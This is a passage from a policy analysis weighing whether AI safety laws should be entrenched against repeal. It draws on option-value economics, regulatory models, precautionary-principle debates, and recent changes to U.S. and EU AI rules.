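Subtracting the value of the ordinary law from the value of the entrenched one gives the test. Entrenchment pays when

p × L × (fall in mistaken repeals) > (1 − p) × B × (rise in mistaken retentions).

The terms have these meanings:

- p is the probability that the step is dangerous.
- L is the loss if people take a dangerous step.
- B is the benefit still to be had from a safe step when the later majority decides, which is 10 in the example.
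- The fall in mistaken repeals is r under the ordinary law minus r under the entrenched one, where r is the chance of repeal if the step is dangerous.
- The rise in mistaken retentions is e under the entrenched law minus e under the ordinary one, where e is the chance that the safeguard stays in force if the step is safe.

Suppose a two-thirds rule cuts the chance of mistaken repeal from 5% to 1% but raises the chance of mistaken retention from 2% to 10%. In the example, the rule avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 × 0.04 = 0.4 from mistaken repeal but adds an expected loss of 0.9 × 10 × 0.08 = 0.72 from mistaken retention, so entrenchment isn't worthwhile. If the loss from mistaken repeal is 10,000 instead of 100, the expected loss avoided rises to 40 and entrenchment is easily worthwhile. The table gives the value of each policy on these assumptions.

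| Policy | Loss of 100 | Loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the step now | 8 | −982 |
| Ban it by ordinary law | 8.32 | −41.18 |
| Ban it and require two thirds for repeal | 8 | −1.9 |
| Ban it so that nobody can ever repeal or evade the ban | 0 | 0 |

With the larger loss, even a rule that blocked every justified repeal would be worth having if it made mistaken repeal just one percentage point less likely. The best policy in the right-hand column is a permanent ban. This is the strongest form of the argument for entrenchment, and it explains why premise 1 matters so much. Mistaken repeal may be a thousand times as bad as mistaken retention if the worst outcome is extinction, but if the worst outcome is a bad decade, L is moderate and the two errors are about equally bad.

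The test multiplies L by p, so a large L alone doesn't justify the two-thirds rule. If a loss of 10,000 has a probability of one in a thousand, p × L is 10, as it was at the start, and the rule fails the test again. Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by more than enough to reverse this result.

B may also be much larger than 10. In the example, people lose one period's benefit when a safeguard is mistakenly kept, but under an unrepealable ban they lose the benefit in every later period. Bostrom's point about the deaths superintelligence could prevent is an argument that B is enormous. If B is 1,000, L is 10,000 and p is 0.1, the two sides of the test are 1,000 and 900 times the changes in error, the same 10 to 9 ratio as before. Any permanent harm from the safeguard itself would also count on the right-hand side.

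The value of a two-thirds rule also depends on how well it separates justified repeals from mistaken ones. If 80% of legislators would vote for repeal given strong evidence of safety, but only 55% would given strong evidence of danger, the rule blocks every mistaken repeal and no justified ones, so it is worth having whatever the values of L and B. If legislators instead vote with their party whatever the evidence, and repeal gets 55% in either case, the rule blocks all repeals, and whether it is worth having depends entirely on the stakes. Supporters of entrenchment sometimes assume the first kind of legislature, and opponents sometimes assume the second.

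### Regulating too early

The example assumes that the safeguard's only drawback is that it delays benefits. Real safeguards also cost money to set up, and some of that money can't be recovered. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, argues that this gives a government a reason to wait before it regulates. If a rule requires power stations to install scrubbers, for example, their owners can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. But environmental damage can also be irreversible, which is a reason to regulate sooner.

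Pindyck gives the example of a policy that ends a source of pollution and costs society $2 billion, all of it unrecoverable. The pollution does $20 of damage per ton each year. In ten years people will learn whether the damage will be $10 or $30 per ton from then on, and the two are equally likely. The policy is worth $500 million under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which favors adopting it now. But a government that waits can avoid the cost if the damage turns out to be low, and including that option makes waiting worth $87 million more than adopting now.

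Immediate adoption can become better than waiting if the damage lasts longer or the policy is easier to undo. If the pollution clears at 1% a year instead of 2%, adopting the policy now is better by $0.162 billion. If the government can cancel the policy after ten years and recover 90% of the cost, adopting it now is better by $0.098 billion. In Pindyck's model, immediate adoption becomes the better choice once about three quarters of the cost is recoverable.

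The easier a safeguard is to repeal, the stronger the case for enacting it before the evidence is clear, which is awkward for supporters of entrenchment. A legislator who is unsure whether a licensing scheme is needed can vote for it as an experiment if a later majority can drop it, but may reasonably vote against it if it would be almost impossible to remove. Entrenchment could therefore leave people with no safeguard during the years when they know least about the danger.

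Repeal doesn't return all the money, since a company that has built a secure data centre to satisfy a licensing rule can't unbuild it when the rule ends. Pindyck notes that people who expect a possible reversal will probably put off some of their spending until they know whether it will happen, which makes the policy cheaper to reverse. But for an AI safeguard, the delayed spending might be on security or testing that would have reduced the risk in the meantime.

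Pindyck also finds that greater uncertainty can strengthen the case for waiting to regulate. If the later damage will be either $0 or $40 per ton, the average is still $20, but waiting is now better by $0.506 billion. The wider spread makes the good outcome better, which increases the regret of a government that has already paid for the policy. The bad outcome does not affect the comparison, because a government that waited would then adopt the policy anyway. This reasoning fails for a step that could cause extinction during the wait, because no government would be left to adopt the policy.

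*The value of waiting in lawmaking* extends the argument to legislation in general. Legislators can't recover the costs of making a law that proves ineffective, and social or economic change can make a good law obsolete. They may therefore do better to postpone a law, even though they lose its benefits in the meantime. In the worked example, a ban is better than allowing the step by only 1, so it would not be worth enacting if it cost more than 1 to set up, even if later majorities could be trusted completely.

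### When learning favours less caution

Arrow and Fisher's conclusion holds for an all-or-nothing choice that closes off later choices. Many decisions about AI are about how much of something to allow, and the harm may build up with use. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a problem of that kind. They asked whether the prospect of learning more about a product that may be toxic should make people consume less of it at first. In their model, the damage depends on how much people consume over two periods, and scientists learn more about the toxicity between the periods.

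Whether people should consume less of a suspect product today because they expect to learn more about its danger depends on their attitudes to risk, because learning has two opposite effects. Better information lets people adjust their later consumption to the true danger, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back today. But their later consumption will also vary more, since it will respond to what they learn. Some people react to a less certain future by saving more, a tendency economists call prudence, and in this problem saving means consuming less of the product now.

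Gollier and colleagues show that expected learning justifies more caution only if prudence is more than twice as strong as risk aversion. If v is the function that relates consumption to wellbeing, the condition is

−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′).

The left side measures prudence, and the bracket on the right measures risk aversion. In a standard family of such functions, a single number describes risk aversion, and the condition holds when that number is below 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of this number ranging from 0.1 to 100.

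They give numerical examples on both sides of the threshold. When the number is 0.5, the prospect of good information cuts first-period consumption from 10 to 4, or to less than 2 if people also can't remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. When the number is 2, learning by itself leads people to consume more at first, but irreversibility leads them to consume less, so the combined effect can go in either direction.

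Later work has not changed this result much. Gollier and Treich say in *Option Value and Precaution* that the expectation of learning more is a weak economic basis for precaution, because effects other than irreversibility interfere. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that Arrow and Fisher's effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, though it can fail.

For AI, the complication applies mainly to state risks, which grow the longer people are exposed to them. A government deciding how widely companies may deploy existing models could reasonably allow more use now because it expects to learn which uses are harmful and restrict them later. Option value more clearly supports banning a single step that might be catastrophic, such as training a system far more capable than any before it. Such a step is close to all-or-nothing, and if it goes badly there may be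 no chance to adjust.

### Two models of AI regulation

Economists have begun to apply these ideas to AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors that have adopted it won't be able to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming.

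The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where it could do the least harm and speeding up as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming a 20% chance of a disaster, which, if it is coming, would take 20 years on average to arrive. They also assume that half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back. Under these assumptions, the probability of a disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and about 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

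In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also gives distant benefits more weight relative to immediate ones, so a few years' delay matters less.

The exact number of years shouldn't carry much weight, because Acemoglu and Lensman say the values they had to choose are hugely uncertain. They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors adopt the technology. If people learn mostly by using it, they would learn less under slow adoption. The more relevant result for repeal is that the best limit is strict at first and loosens as evidence of safety accumulates. The losses from a limit that nobody could loosen would therefore grow with every year without a disaster.

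The model in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning. People learn by doing when a firm scales up a technology and sees what happens, and by waiting when effects at the existing scale show up over time. The firm in the model can't reverse an increase in scale. It knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, perhaps because other people would bear some of the harm.

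Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator sets a maximum scale based on what it has learned so far. The firm pays no tax below the maximum and may not exceed it. They prove that this rule is robust, meaning that no other rule gives the regulator a better result in the worst case, across the possibilities the model allows for what the firm knows and how it feels about risk. This is partly because a firm more willing to take risks than the regulator will stay below the limit only when it has a good reason to, and the regulator would then want it to stay there too.

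Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier model, in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), shows what the hard limit protects against. They describe a worst case, called weak optimism, in which the firm gradually becomes more confident because no disaster happens. At every stage it is just confident enough to continue, although a regulator with the same information would stop. Without a hard limit, even a small difference in attitudes to risk can lead to very bad results.

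A regulator may announce a good rule and later want to abandon it. For example, a firm might stall in the hope that the regulator will offer easier terms. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if the regulator never has a better one to switch to, whatever has happened so far. In the second theorem of their 2026 paper, they prove that when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only robust rule with this property. It is therefore the only robust rule in their model that the regulator will want to keep without having committed to it.

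Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator with stable aims can manage without binding itself, even when the firm knows more than the regulator does. Under such a regulator, a well-designed safeguard would survive on its merits, without entrenchment. But the theorem assumes that the regulator's aims never change. If an election brings in a regulator that cares less about harm to other people, the new regulator may well want a higher limit, and the theorem does not rule this out.

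### When option value supports binding

Losing a later choice never helps a single decision-maker with steady aims and sound judgement. At best, they lose a choice they wouldn't have used. The test for entrenchment gives the same answer. If later majorities never repeal a needed safeguard, entrenchment has no mistaken repeals to prevent, and a rule that blocks even one justified repeal does more harm than good. Repeal is itself an option, and entrenchment makes it harder to use. Option value therefore supports restraint now, while people are still learning, but taken alone it counts against making that restraint hard to lift.

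The case for binding the people who decide later also depends on the claim that they will have worse aims or worse judgement than those who bind them. A later majority might care only about benefits that arrive before the next election, or might refuse to believe good evidence of danger. In either case, the legislature may do better to restrict the choice than to leave it to people who may misuse it.

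Disagreement between the earlier and later majorities isn't enough to justify making a safeguard hard to repeal. Suppose the safeguard forbids a step that would gain 10 if safe and lose 100 if dangerous, and research cuts the probability of danger from 10% to 1%. Taking the step in the second period is then worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so repeal is the right choice even though some danger remains. A legislator who still believed the old figure would value the step at −1 and think repeal reckless. Waiting was supposed to produce this kind of change of mind, so a legislature that entrenches a safeguard to prevent it loses the benefit of waiting.

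*The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) models voters who can carry out a project now or postpone the decision. In the model, the best voting rule is a supermajority, and society may even be better off if postponement is impossible. A single investor can always ignore an option to postpone, so the harm must come from deciding as a group. Repealing a ban on an irreversible step is much like voting for the step, so the result gives some support to a two-thirds rule for repeal, even if later voters judge as well as present ones. This argument holds only if what a majority would choose differs from what would be best for everyone. A supermajority rule can also backfire in the model, because some voters become more willing to approve the project in the first period.

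Gollier and colleagues end their paper by suggesting that precautionary rules could also protect society against opportunistic decision-makers it can't monitor properly. If later majorities are likely to be opportunistic, that is a reason to bind them, but the evidence that they are has to come from how legislators behave when a safeguard becomes inconvenient.

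## Precautionary reasoning on both sides

The test for entrenchment multiplies each possible loss by its probability, but nobody has a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe. The precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting against serious possible harm before anyone has proved it, is meant for this kind of problem. Supporters of entrenchment use it to argue that a safeguard should stay until somebody shows it isn't needed. Opponents can use it too, because a rule that nobody can change may also do serious harm that nobody has proved.

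### Weak and strong versions

The precautionary principle grew out of past failures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that regulators often ignored early warnings, such as those about asbestos and lung disease, because nobody had proved a causal link. When the proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. German environmental policy adopted a forerunner of the principle in the mid-1970s. By 2003, variations on it had appeared in at least fourteen international documents, according to a count cited in Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*.

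The most familiar version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is a weak version because it rules out only one reason for inaction. A later majority that accepted the principle couldn't repeal an AI safeguard merely because the danger was unproved, but could repeal it because a cheaper measure would work as well.

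Strong versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. Under the UN's World Charter for Nature (1982), activities "should not proceed" while people don't fully understand their potential adverse effects. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up the Wingspread Statement in 1998. It calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even when some causal links are unproved, and it puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent.

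On this view, anyone who wanted to lift a ban on an AI system would have to show that the system was safe. A two-thirds rule also favours keeping the ban, but it requires more votes rather than better evidence. A party with 60% of the seats could fail to repeal the ban despite excellent evidence of safety, but with 70% it could repeal the ban without any.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) rejects the strong version of the precautionary principle but defends two narrower principles. Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or how likely it is, they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. This rests on the same reasoning as option value. The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst case whenever a catastrophe is possible.

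Sunstein gives three grounds for the catastrophe principle. People sometimes underrate very large but unlikely losses. Politicians may delay without good reason when a precaution costs money now and brings benefits in the distant future. In some cases nobody can assign probabilities at all, a situation economists call uncertainty rather than risk. The point about politicians is the most useful to supporters of entrenchment, because a majority tempted to put off a costly safeguard would be tempted to repeal it for the same reason.

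### The least bad worst case

Philosophers have often tried to make the precautionary principle precise with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a step in AI development could cause a loss of 10,000, while banning it would at worst sacrifice a benefit of 10. Maximin favours the ban whether the chance of that loss is one in ten or one in a billion.

That indifference to probability makes maximin a poor general rule. In the encyclopedia's example, one option pays 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, and the other pays 15 and 5. Maximin picks the first option, even if the first scenario is 99% likely. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that the rule is reasonable only under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

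1. The decision-makers have no probabilities for the outcomes, or only very unreliable ones.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. For AI, the wide spread of expert estimates suggests that condition 1 holds, extinction satisfies condition 3, and the evidence on loss of control is probably strong enough to satisfy condition 4. Condition 2 is much more doubtful. A healthy legislator might be content with the world as it is, but a patient whom better medicine could save has much to gain above that minimum. Bostrom's argument about the lives that superintelligence could extend is a direct challenge to condition 2.

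In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions describe an easy case. When a precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe and has only minor drawbacks, most decision rules recommend it, so the example gives little guidance for harder choices. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) uses examples from navigation to argue that no single rule or formula captures precaution.

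Maximin can even count against a precaution that might not work. The encyclopedia describes an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save the lake or make no difference, but either way it would harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst result of treatment is −17 and the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours doing nothing. A rival rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best one available in the same circumstances and minimises the largest shortfall. This rule favours treatment, because the largest shortfall is 5 with treatment, if the chemical fails, and 7 without it, if the chemical would have worked.

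If foreign developers might ignore a national AI ban, its worst case is the catastrophe plus the cost of the ban. That is slightly worse than the catastrophe alone, so the ban fails under maximin. Anyone who defends the ban on maximin grounds therefore has to show that it would prevent the catastrophe, which is a demanding requirement for a national law. Under minimax regret, the ban is the better choice as long as it might work.

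### From a duty to regulate to entrenchment

The precautionary principle might also create a legal duty. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI's existential risk. Scientists disagree about whether AI threatens human survival, but many leading researchers are worried, and Druzin and colleagues think this is enough to meet the Rio Declaration's threshold. They compare the situation to the 1991 climate negotiations, where Vanuatu's ambassador said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" and small island states wanted governments to act before the science was settled.

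Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle applies outside environmental law, since treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and the World Trade Organization's food-safety rules already use it. They also argue that it can require action as well as justify it. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must take care even when the evidence is insufficient, provided there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

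The last part of their argument relies on the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee expects states to protect people from "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and a state must supervise private companies as well as its own officials. Human-rights claims also have a practical advantage, because several international bodies can already hear them.

Parts of this argument are open to dispute. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to accept that precaution reverses the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the reversal doesn't yet have enough international support, but they would still place the burden on AI developers, who know the most about their own products. The Human Rights Committee endorsed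 precaution in a passage about environmental damage and climate change, so extending it to AI is an argument by analogy.

Critics of AI regulation also object to its costs. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that the benefits of AI are certain and the existential risk is not, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that the standard in the Rio Declaration is cost-effectiveness, meaning the cheapest way of reaching a given level of safety, and that a measure's benefits need not exceed its costs. They add that Sunstein, whose criticisms McGinnis relies on, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

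If Druzin and colleagues are right, a government that repealed its only AI safeguard without replacing it would break international law, even if its own constitution allowed the repeal. But the duty to deal with the threat doesn't require any particular rule, so a later majority could replace a ban with a licensing scheme. On the weaker reading, precaution permits states to regulate but doesn't require them to, so a later majority could stop regulating.

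Supporters of entrenchment have to extend precautionary reasoning from enacting safeguards to repealing them. They can argue that if scientific doubt is a bad reason for failing to enact a safeguard, it is an equally bad reason for repealing one, since the danger is the same. Likewise, if those who want to take a dangerous step bear the burden of proof, so does a majority that wants to permit it. Maximin seems to favour keeping the safeguard, because the worst result of repealing it by mistake is extinction, while the worst result of keeping it by mistake is a lost benefit. Finally, supporters can cite Sunstein's point about politicians to argue that a later majority under pressure to save money will give these considerations too little weight. They conclude that a simple majority shouldn't be enough to lift the safeguard.

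### Risks on every side

Each of those steps assumes that the serious danger lies in repeal. Sunstein objects that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option usually carries some danger and the principle therefore forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. For example, a ban on advanced AI could threaten human health by delaying new medicines, so a rule that requires precautions against any such threat counts against the ban as well as the technology.

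Sunstein thinks people find guidance in the precautionary principle only because they look at some risks and not others. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, worry about dangers that come easily to mind, and often neglect probabilities and the wider effects of regulation. A legislature voting a week after an AI disaster would have the danger vividly in mind and might hardly think about cures that nobody has invented yet. Making its law hard to repeal would protect a judgement formed in bad conditions. In discussing the two narrower principles, Sunstein also warns that regulation may itself cause irreversible harm, and that eliminating the worst case sometimes creates far more serious problems than it solves.

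Several philosophers have tried to rescue the principle. One proposal is to apply it only when the evidence of harm passes a fixed threshold. Steel replies that the evidence of harm from a precaution may pass the threshold too, and then the principle still recommends both for and against it. Another proposal, from Per Sandin, is to judge a precaution only against the danger it is meant to prevent. On that view, giving antibiotics before surgery is a precaution against infection, and the risk of breeding resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel sees no good reason to leave a plausible and significant harm out of the decision.

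Others have argued that a duty not to cause harm is stronger than a duty to prevent it. This doesn't help a regulator justify a ban. Enacting a ban is an action, so under this argument the harm the ban causes would weigh more heavily than the harm it prevents.

Neil Manson raised another objection in 2002 to what he called the catastrophe principle, which tells people to prevent any activity that might lead to catastrophe, however small the probability. He pointed out that a precaution might also lead to catastrophe in the long run, since almost anything is possible. He compared the principle to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. But God might punish people who believe for that reason. Similarly, banning an AI system to prevent a takeover might allow a plague that only that system could have stopped.

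The usual reply is that a catastrophe must be plausible to justify precaution. Hopster, a philosopher who writes about climate risk, notes that this requirement goes by several names, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". The encyclopedia describes a similar rule from David Resnik, who says people should take reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. Resnik judges plausibility by criteria such as coherence, precedent and explanatory power, and thinks a threat can be plausible even if it is very unlikely.

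A plausibility test rules out angry gods and most science fiction, but not every rival catastrophe. An engineered pandemic is plausible, and it's also plausible that advanced AI would help people stop one. Once we include that possibility, maximin gives little basis for choosing between an ordinary ban and a permanent one. In the table, either catastrophe has a value of −10,000 and a safe step has a value of 10.

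| Policy | The step is dangerous | The step is safe | Only the step can avert another catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the step | −10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Ban it by ordinary law | 0, or −10,000 after a mistaken repeal | 10 after repeal, otherwise 0 | 10 after repeal in time, otherwise −10,000 |
| Ban it permanently | 0 | 0 | −10,000 |

Every policy now has a worst outcome of −10,000, so maximin ranks them equally. It favours the permanent ban only if people leave out the last column, and the ordinary ban only if they trust later majorities to repeal it when, and only when, they should. To choose between the policies, a legislature has to judge which catastrophe is more likely, a judgement maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

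Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, offers a rule that also counts lost benefits. A decision-maker who has no usable probabilities picks a weight, α, between 0 and 1, and scores each option as

α × (worst plausible outcome) + (1 − α) × (best plausible outcome).

If α is 1, this is maximin. Suppose the step could cause a loss of 10,000 or bring a benefit of 1,000, and a ban is worth 0. Allowing the step and banning it score equally when α is one eleventh, so only a very optimistic legislator, with an α below that, would allow it. If the possible benefit were as large as the possible loss, any legislator with an α below one half would allow it. Farber's rule can therefore support strong caution, but how strong depends on the possible benefit as well as the possible loss.

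### Steel's two tests

Steel thinks the precautionary principle can be defended against the charge of incoherence if its users take proportionality seriously. Lawyers usually define proportionality vaguely, as matching the precaution to the risk. Steel replaces this definition with two tests. First, a precaution must be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle that recommends it doesn't also recommend against it. Second, among the consistent precautions, people should choose an efficient one, which gives the protection they want with the least burden.

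To apply the tests, people first have to decide how serious a harm must be and how much evidence of it they need. If the principle covers any plausible and serious harm to health, a ban on training AI systems far more capable than today's fails the consistency test, because delaying medical progress would plausibly lead to deaths. The ban's supporters can avoid this by limiting the principle to existential catastrophe. A ban enacted by ordinary statute would then probably pass the test. It might prolong people's exposure to the misuse of existing models, or leave them without a defence against some other disaster, but a majority that saw this happening could lift it.

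The ordinary ban might still fail the efficiency test. A licensing scheme that stopped only dangerous systems would give the same protection at lower cost, if inspectors could reliably identify those systems. AISI has found that advanced models are becoming harder to monitor, which suggests that inspectors may not be able to do this. As long as they can't, a ban is plausibly efficient.

Making the same ban unamendable would make the precautionary principle inconsistent, because the principle would then support both adopting and rejecting it. If people need advanced AI to fulfil much of humanity's long-term potential, an effective ban that nobody could ever lift would be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition. Nobody knows whether people do need it, but the idea is plausible, and supporters of the ban require only plausibility when they argue that AI is dangerous. Enforcing such a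 ban for centuries might also require powers that an authoritarian government could use to make its own rule permanent.

Supporters could limit the principle further, to extinction alone. The main problem is then that a ban meant to prevent extinction could plausibly cause it if nobody can ever end the ban, because other risks accumulate over time. Suppose other dangers have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing extinction each year, and only advanced AI could remove them. A ten-year ban would expose people to about a 1% chance of extinction, and a thousand-year ban to about 63%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but any steady yearly risk accumulates in the same way.

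The ban's supporters have a better argument on efficiency. However light its burdens, a precaution is efficient only if it gives the protection people want, and an ordinary ban won't do that if a later majority is likely to repeal it by mistake. This may justify some entrenchment, but not the most extreme kind. A two-thirds rule, or a requirement that two successive legislatures vote for repeal, would prevent some mistaken repeals and still allow repeal when it is warranted. An unamendable clause would have to prevent many more mistaken repeals to justify its extra burdens, and it would still fail the consistency test.

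### Who decides once people know more

Precautionary measures are often meant to be temporary. The World Trade Organization's food-safety agreement lets a government "provisionally" restrict a product when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but the government must then look for better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. The international lawyer James Crawford, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, describes precautionary regulation as justified "until the risk is disproved". If AI safeguards followed this model, someone would have to be able to loosen them.

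Gardiner's conditions can also stop being met. Maximin is reasonable only while the probabilities are missing or very unreliable, so if researchers learn that a system has a 1% chance of causing disaster, condition 1 no longer holds and people should weigh that chance against the benefits. If a legislature entrenches a safeguard on maximin grounds, the safeguard may therefore remain in force after those grounds no longer apply. Even then, a 1% chance of extinction could be an excellent reason to keep it.

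Somebody still has to judge whether people have learned enough. A majority that wants repeal will be inclined to say they have, and a company that profits from the ban will be inclined to disagree. The precautionary principle offers little help in choosing whether a legislature, a court, an expert agency or a popular vote should decide. The Rio Declaration assigns precaution to states without specifying which part of the state should decide. The Wingspread Statement is more specific about procedure, calling for an "open, informed and democratic" process that includes potentially affected parties and considers every alternative, including no action. Either a simple majority vote or a two-thirds vote could meet that standard.

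Better evidence wouldn't remove every disagreement. Farber's rule weighs the best plausible outcome against the worst, using a weight called α. Research can improve estimates of both outcomes, but choosing α is a value judgement, which Farber thinks the responsible officials should make openly. An earlier and a later legislature could agree on all the facts about an AI system and still disagree about how much potential benefit to give up for how much safety. If the earlier legislature entrenches a ban, it also imposes its attitude to risk on the later one, and it needs some reason other than precaution for thinking that its attitude should prevail.

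## Why later majorities might repeal a needed safeguard

An earlier legislature would have a better reason to impose its judgement on a later one if it could show that the later one was likely to make a particular mistake. Premise 3 is that later majorities may repeal a safeguard that people still need, and premise 4 is that entrenchment makes this less likely. Most of the evidence comes from other long-term policies, because few AI laws are old enough for anyone to have tried to repeal them.

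### Pressures toward repeal

A licensing rule costs companies money this year. If it works, the benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen, and nobody can identify the people it saved. González-Ricoy's *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term* surveys research on why governments neglect such long-term benefits. Voters want results soon, and politicians want to win the next election. People also underestimate unlikely disasters and care less about victims they can't picture. Even a government that avoids these errors needs its successors to keep paying for the policy, and they may be tempted to stop. The survey quotes a Spanish official, Álvaro Nadal, who defended cuts to research spending on the grounds that such spending was "no profitable option in the short term".

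Democracies give in to this temptation to different degrees. González-Ricoy notes that they differ widely in how much debt they build up, how much they invest in education and how well they preserve their forests. In one study in the survey, Shane Frederick found that people valued future lives less mainly because they weren't sure that those people would exist or that the policy would help them. Once Frederick controlled for that uncertainty, the difference disappeared. Voters might therefore keep an expensive AI safeguard if they believed it worked, but a working safeguard produces little visible evidence that it works.

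Companies have more to gain from repeal than any single voter has to lose, so they have a stronger reason to lobby. However, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that some leaders of the companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. President Donald Trump has resisted a slowdown because he is concerned that China would gain an advantage.

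Legislators may not be able to tell whether repealing a safeguard under pressure from a rival state is a mistake. If China would build a dangerous system whatever the United States did, an American ban would prevent less harm, and repealing it might be right. But each government might repeal its ban only because it expects the other to race ahead, even though both would prefer that neither did.

Complacency is easier to recognise as an error. When people are already using a technology, years without a disaster are a good reason to relax somewhat, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. But if a ban has stopped anyone from taking a dangerous step, 20 years without a disaster are no evidence of how dangerous the step is, because nobody has taken it. A later majority should therefore be as worried as people were when the ban began, unless researchers have learned something by other means.

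Finally, changes of government create pressure to repeal safeguards. In 2001, Israel created a Commissioner for Future Generations, who could delay legislation that might harm future people, and it closed the office after one term. Hungary set up a similar office in 2008 and downgraded it in 2012. González-Ricoy notes that governments usually create such offices by ordinary statute, which makes them easy to abolish, and that the children and unborn people they represent have no political power to defend the offices.

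The Hungarian case counts against premise 4. The governing coalition held just over two thirds of the seats in parliament and used them to pass a new constitution, so a two-thirds rule would not have protected the office.

González-Ricoy also argues that an institution that is easy to undo may be worse than none, because people bear the cost of setting it up and then lose it before it does any good. Pindyck found that a policy is more worth adopting early if it is easy to cancel, but he assumed that people could recover much of the cost, whereas González-Ricoy has in mind costs that they can't recover. A ban on training very large models needs little investment, so even a few years of it may be worthwhile, but a licensing scheme that takes years to recruit inspectors may achieve little before the next government abolishes it.

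### What has happened to AI rules

The clearest reversal in the United States was the revocation of Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Among other things, the order required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. President Donald Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new administration, and reported the revocation to Congress in a letter printed as *House Document 119-28* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

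Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order is weak evidence of what he, or anyone else, had concluded about AI. It was part of a much larger order, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which complained about border policy and climate regulation and promised to "unleash the potential of the American citizen". That order revoked 78 orders and actions, including several on racial equity, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Executive Order* (2025). No legislature voted on Biden's order or on its removal. Nobody has shown that Biden's order would have prevented a catastrophe, so repealing it isn't a proven mistake. Its supporters could have protected it better with an ordinary statute, which a new president can't revoke alone.

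The European Union's AI Act is a better test, because elected legislators voted to change it. The Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and credit. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and medical devices. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a guide by the law firm Cooley.

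The legislators had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready and several national authorities were late too. They also faced commercial pressure. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the final vote, a minister from Cyprus described the change as a step toward "a more competitive European Union".

While weakening parts of the Act, the legislators also added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. They kept the rules for general-purpose AI models, the part of the Act closest to catastrophic risk, on schedule. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the European Commission had wanted the duties for high-risk systems to apply only once it decided that the standards were ready. Parliament and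 the Council, which represents national governments, rejected this and set fixed dates.

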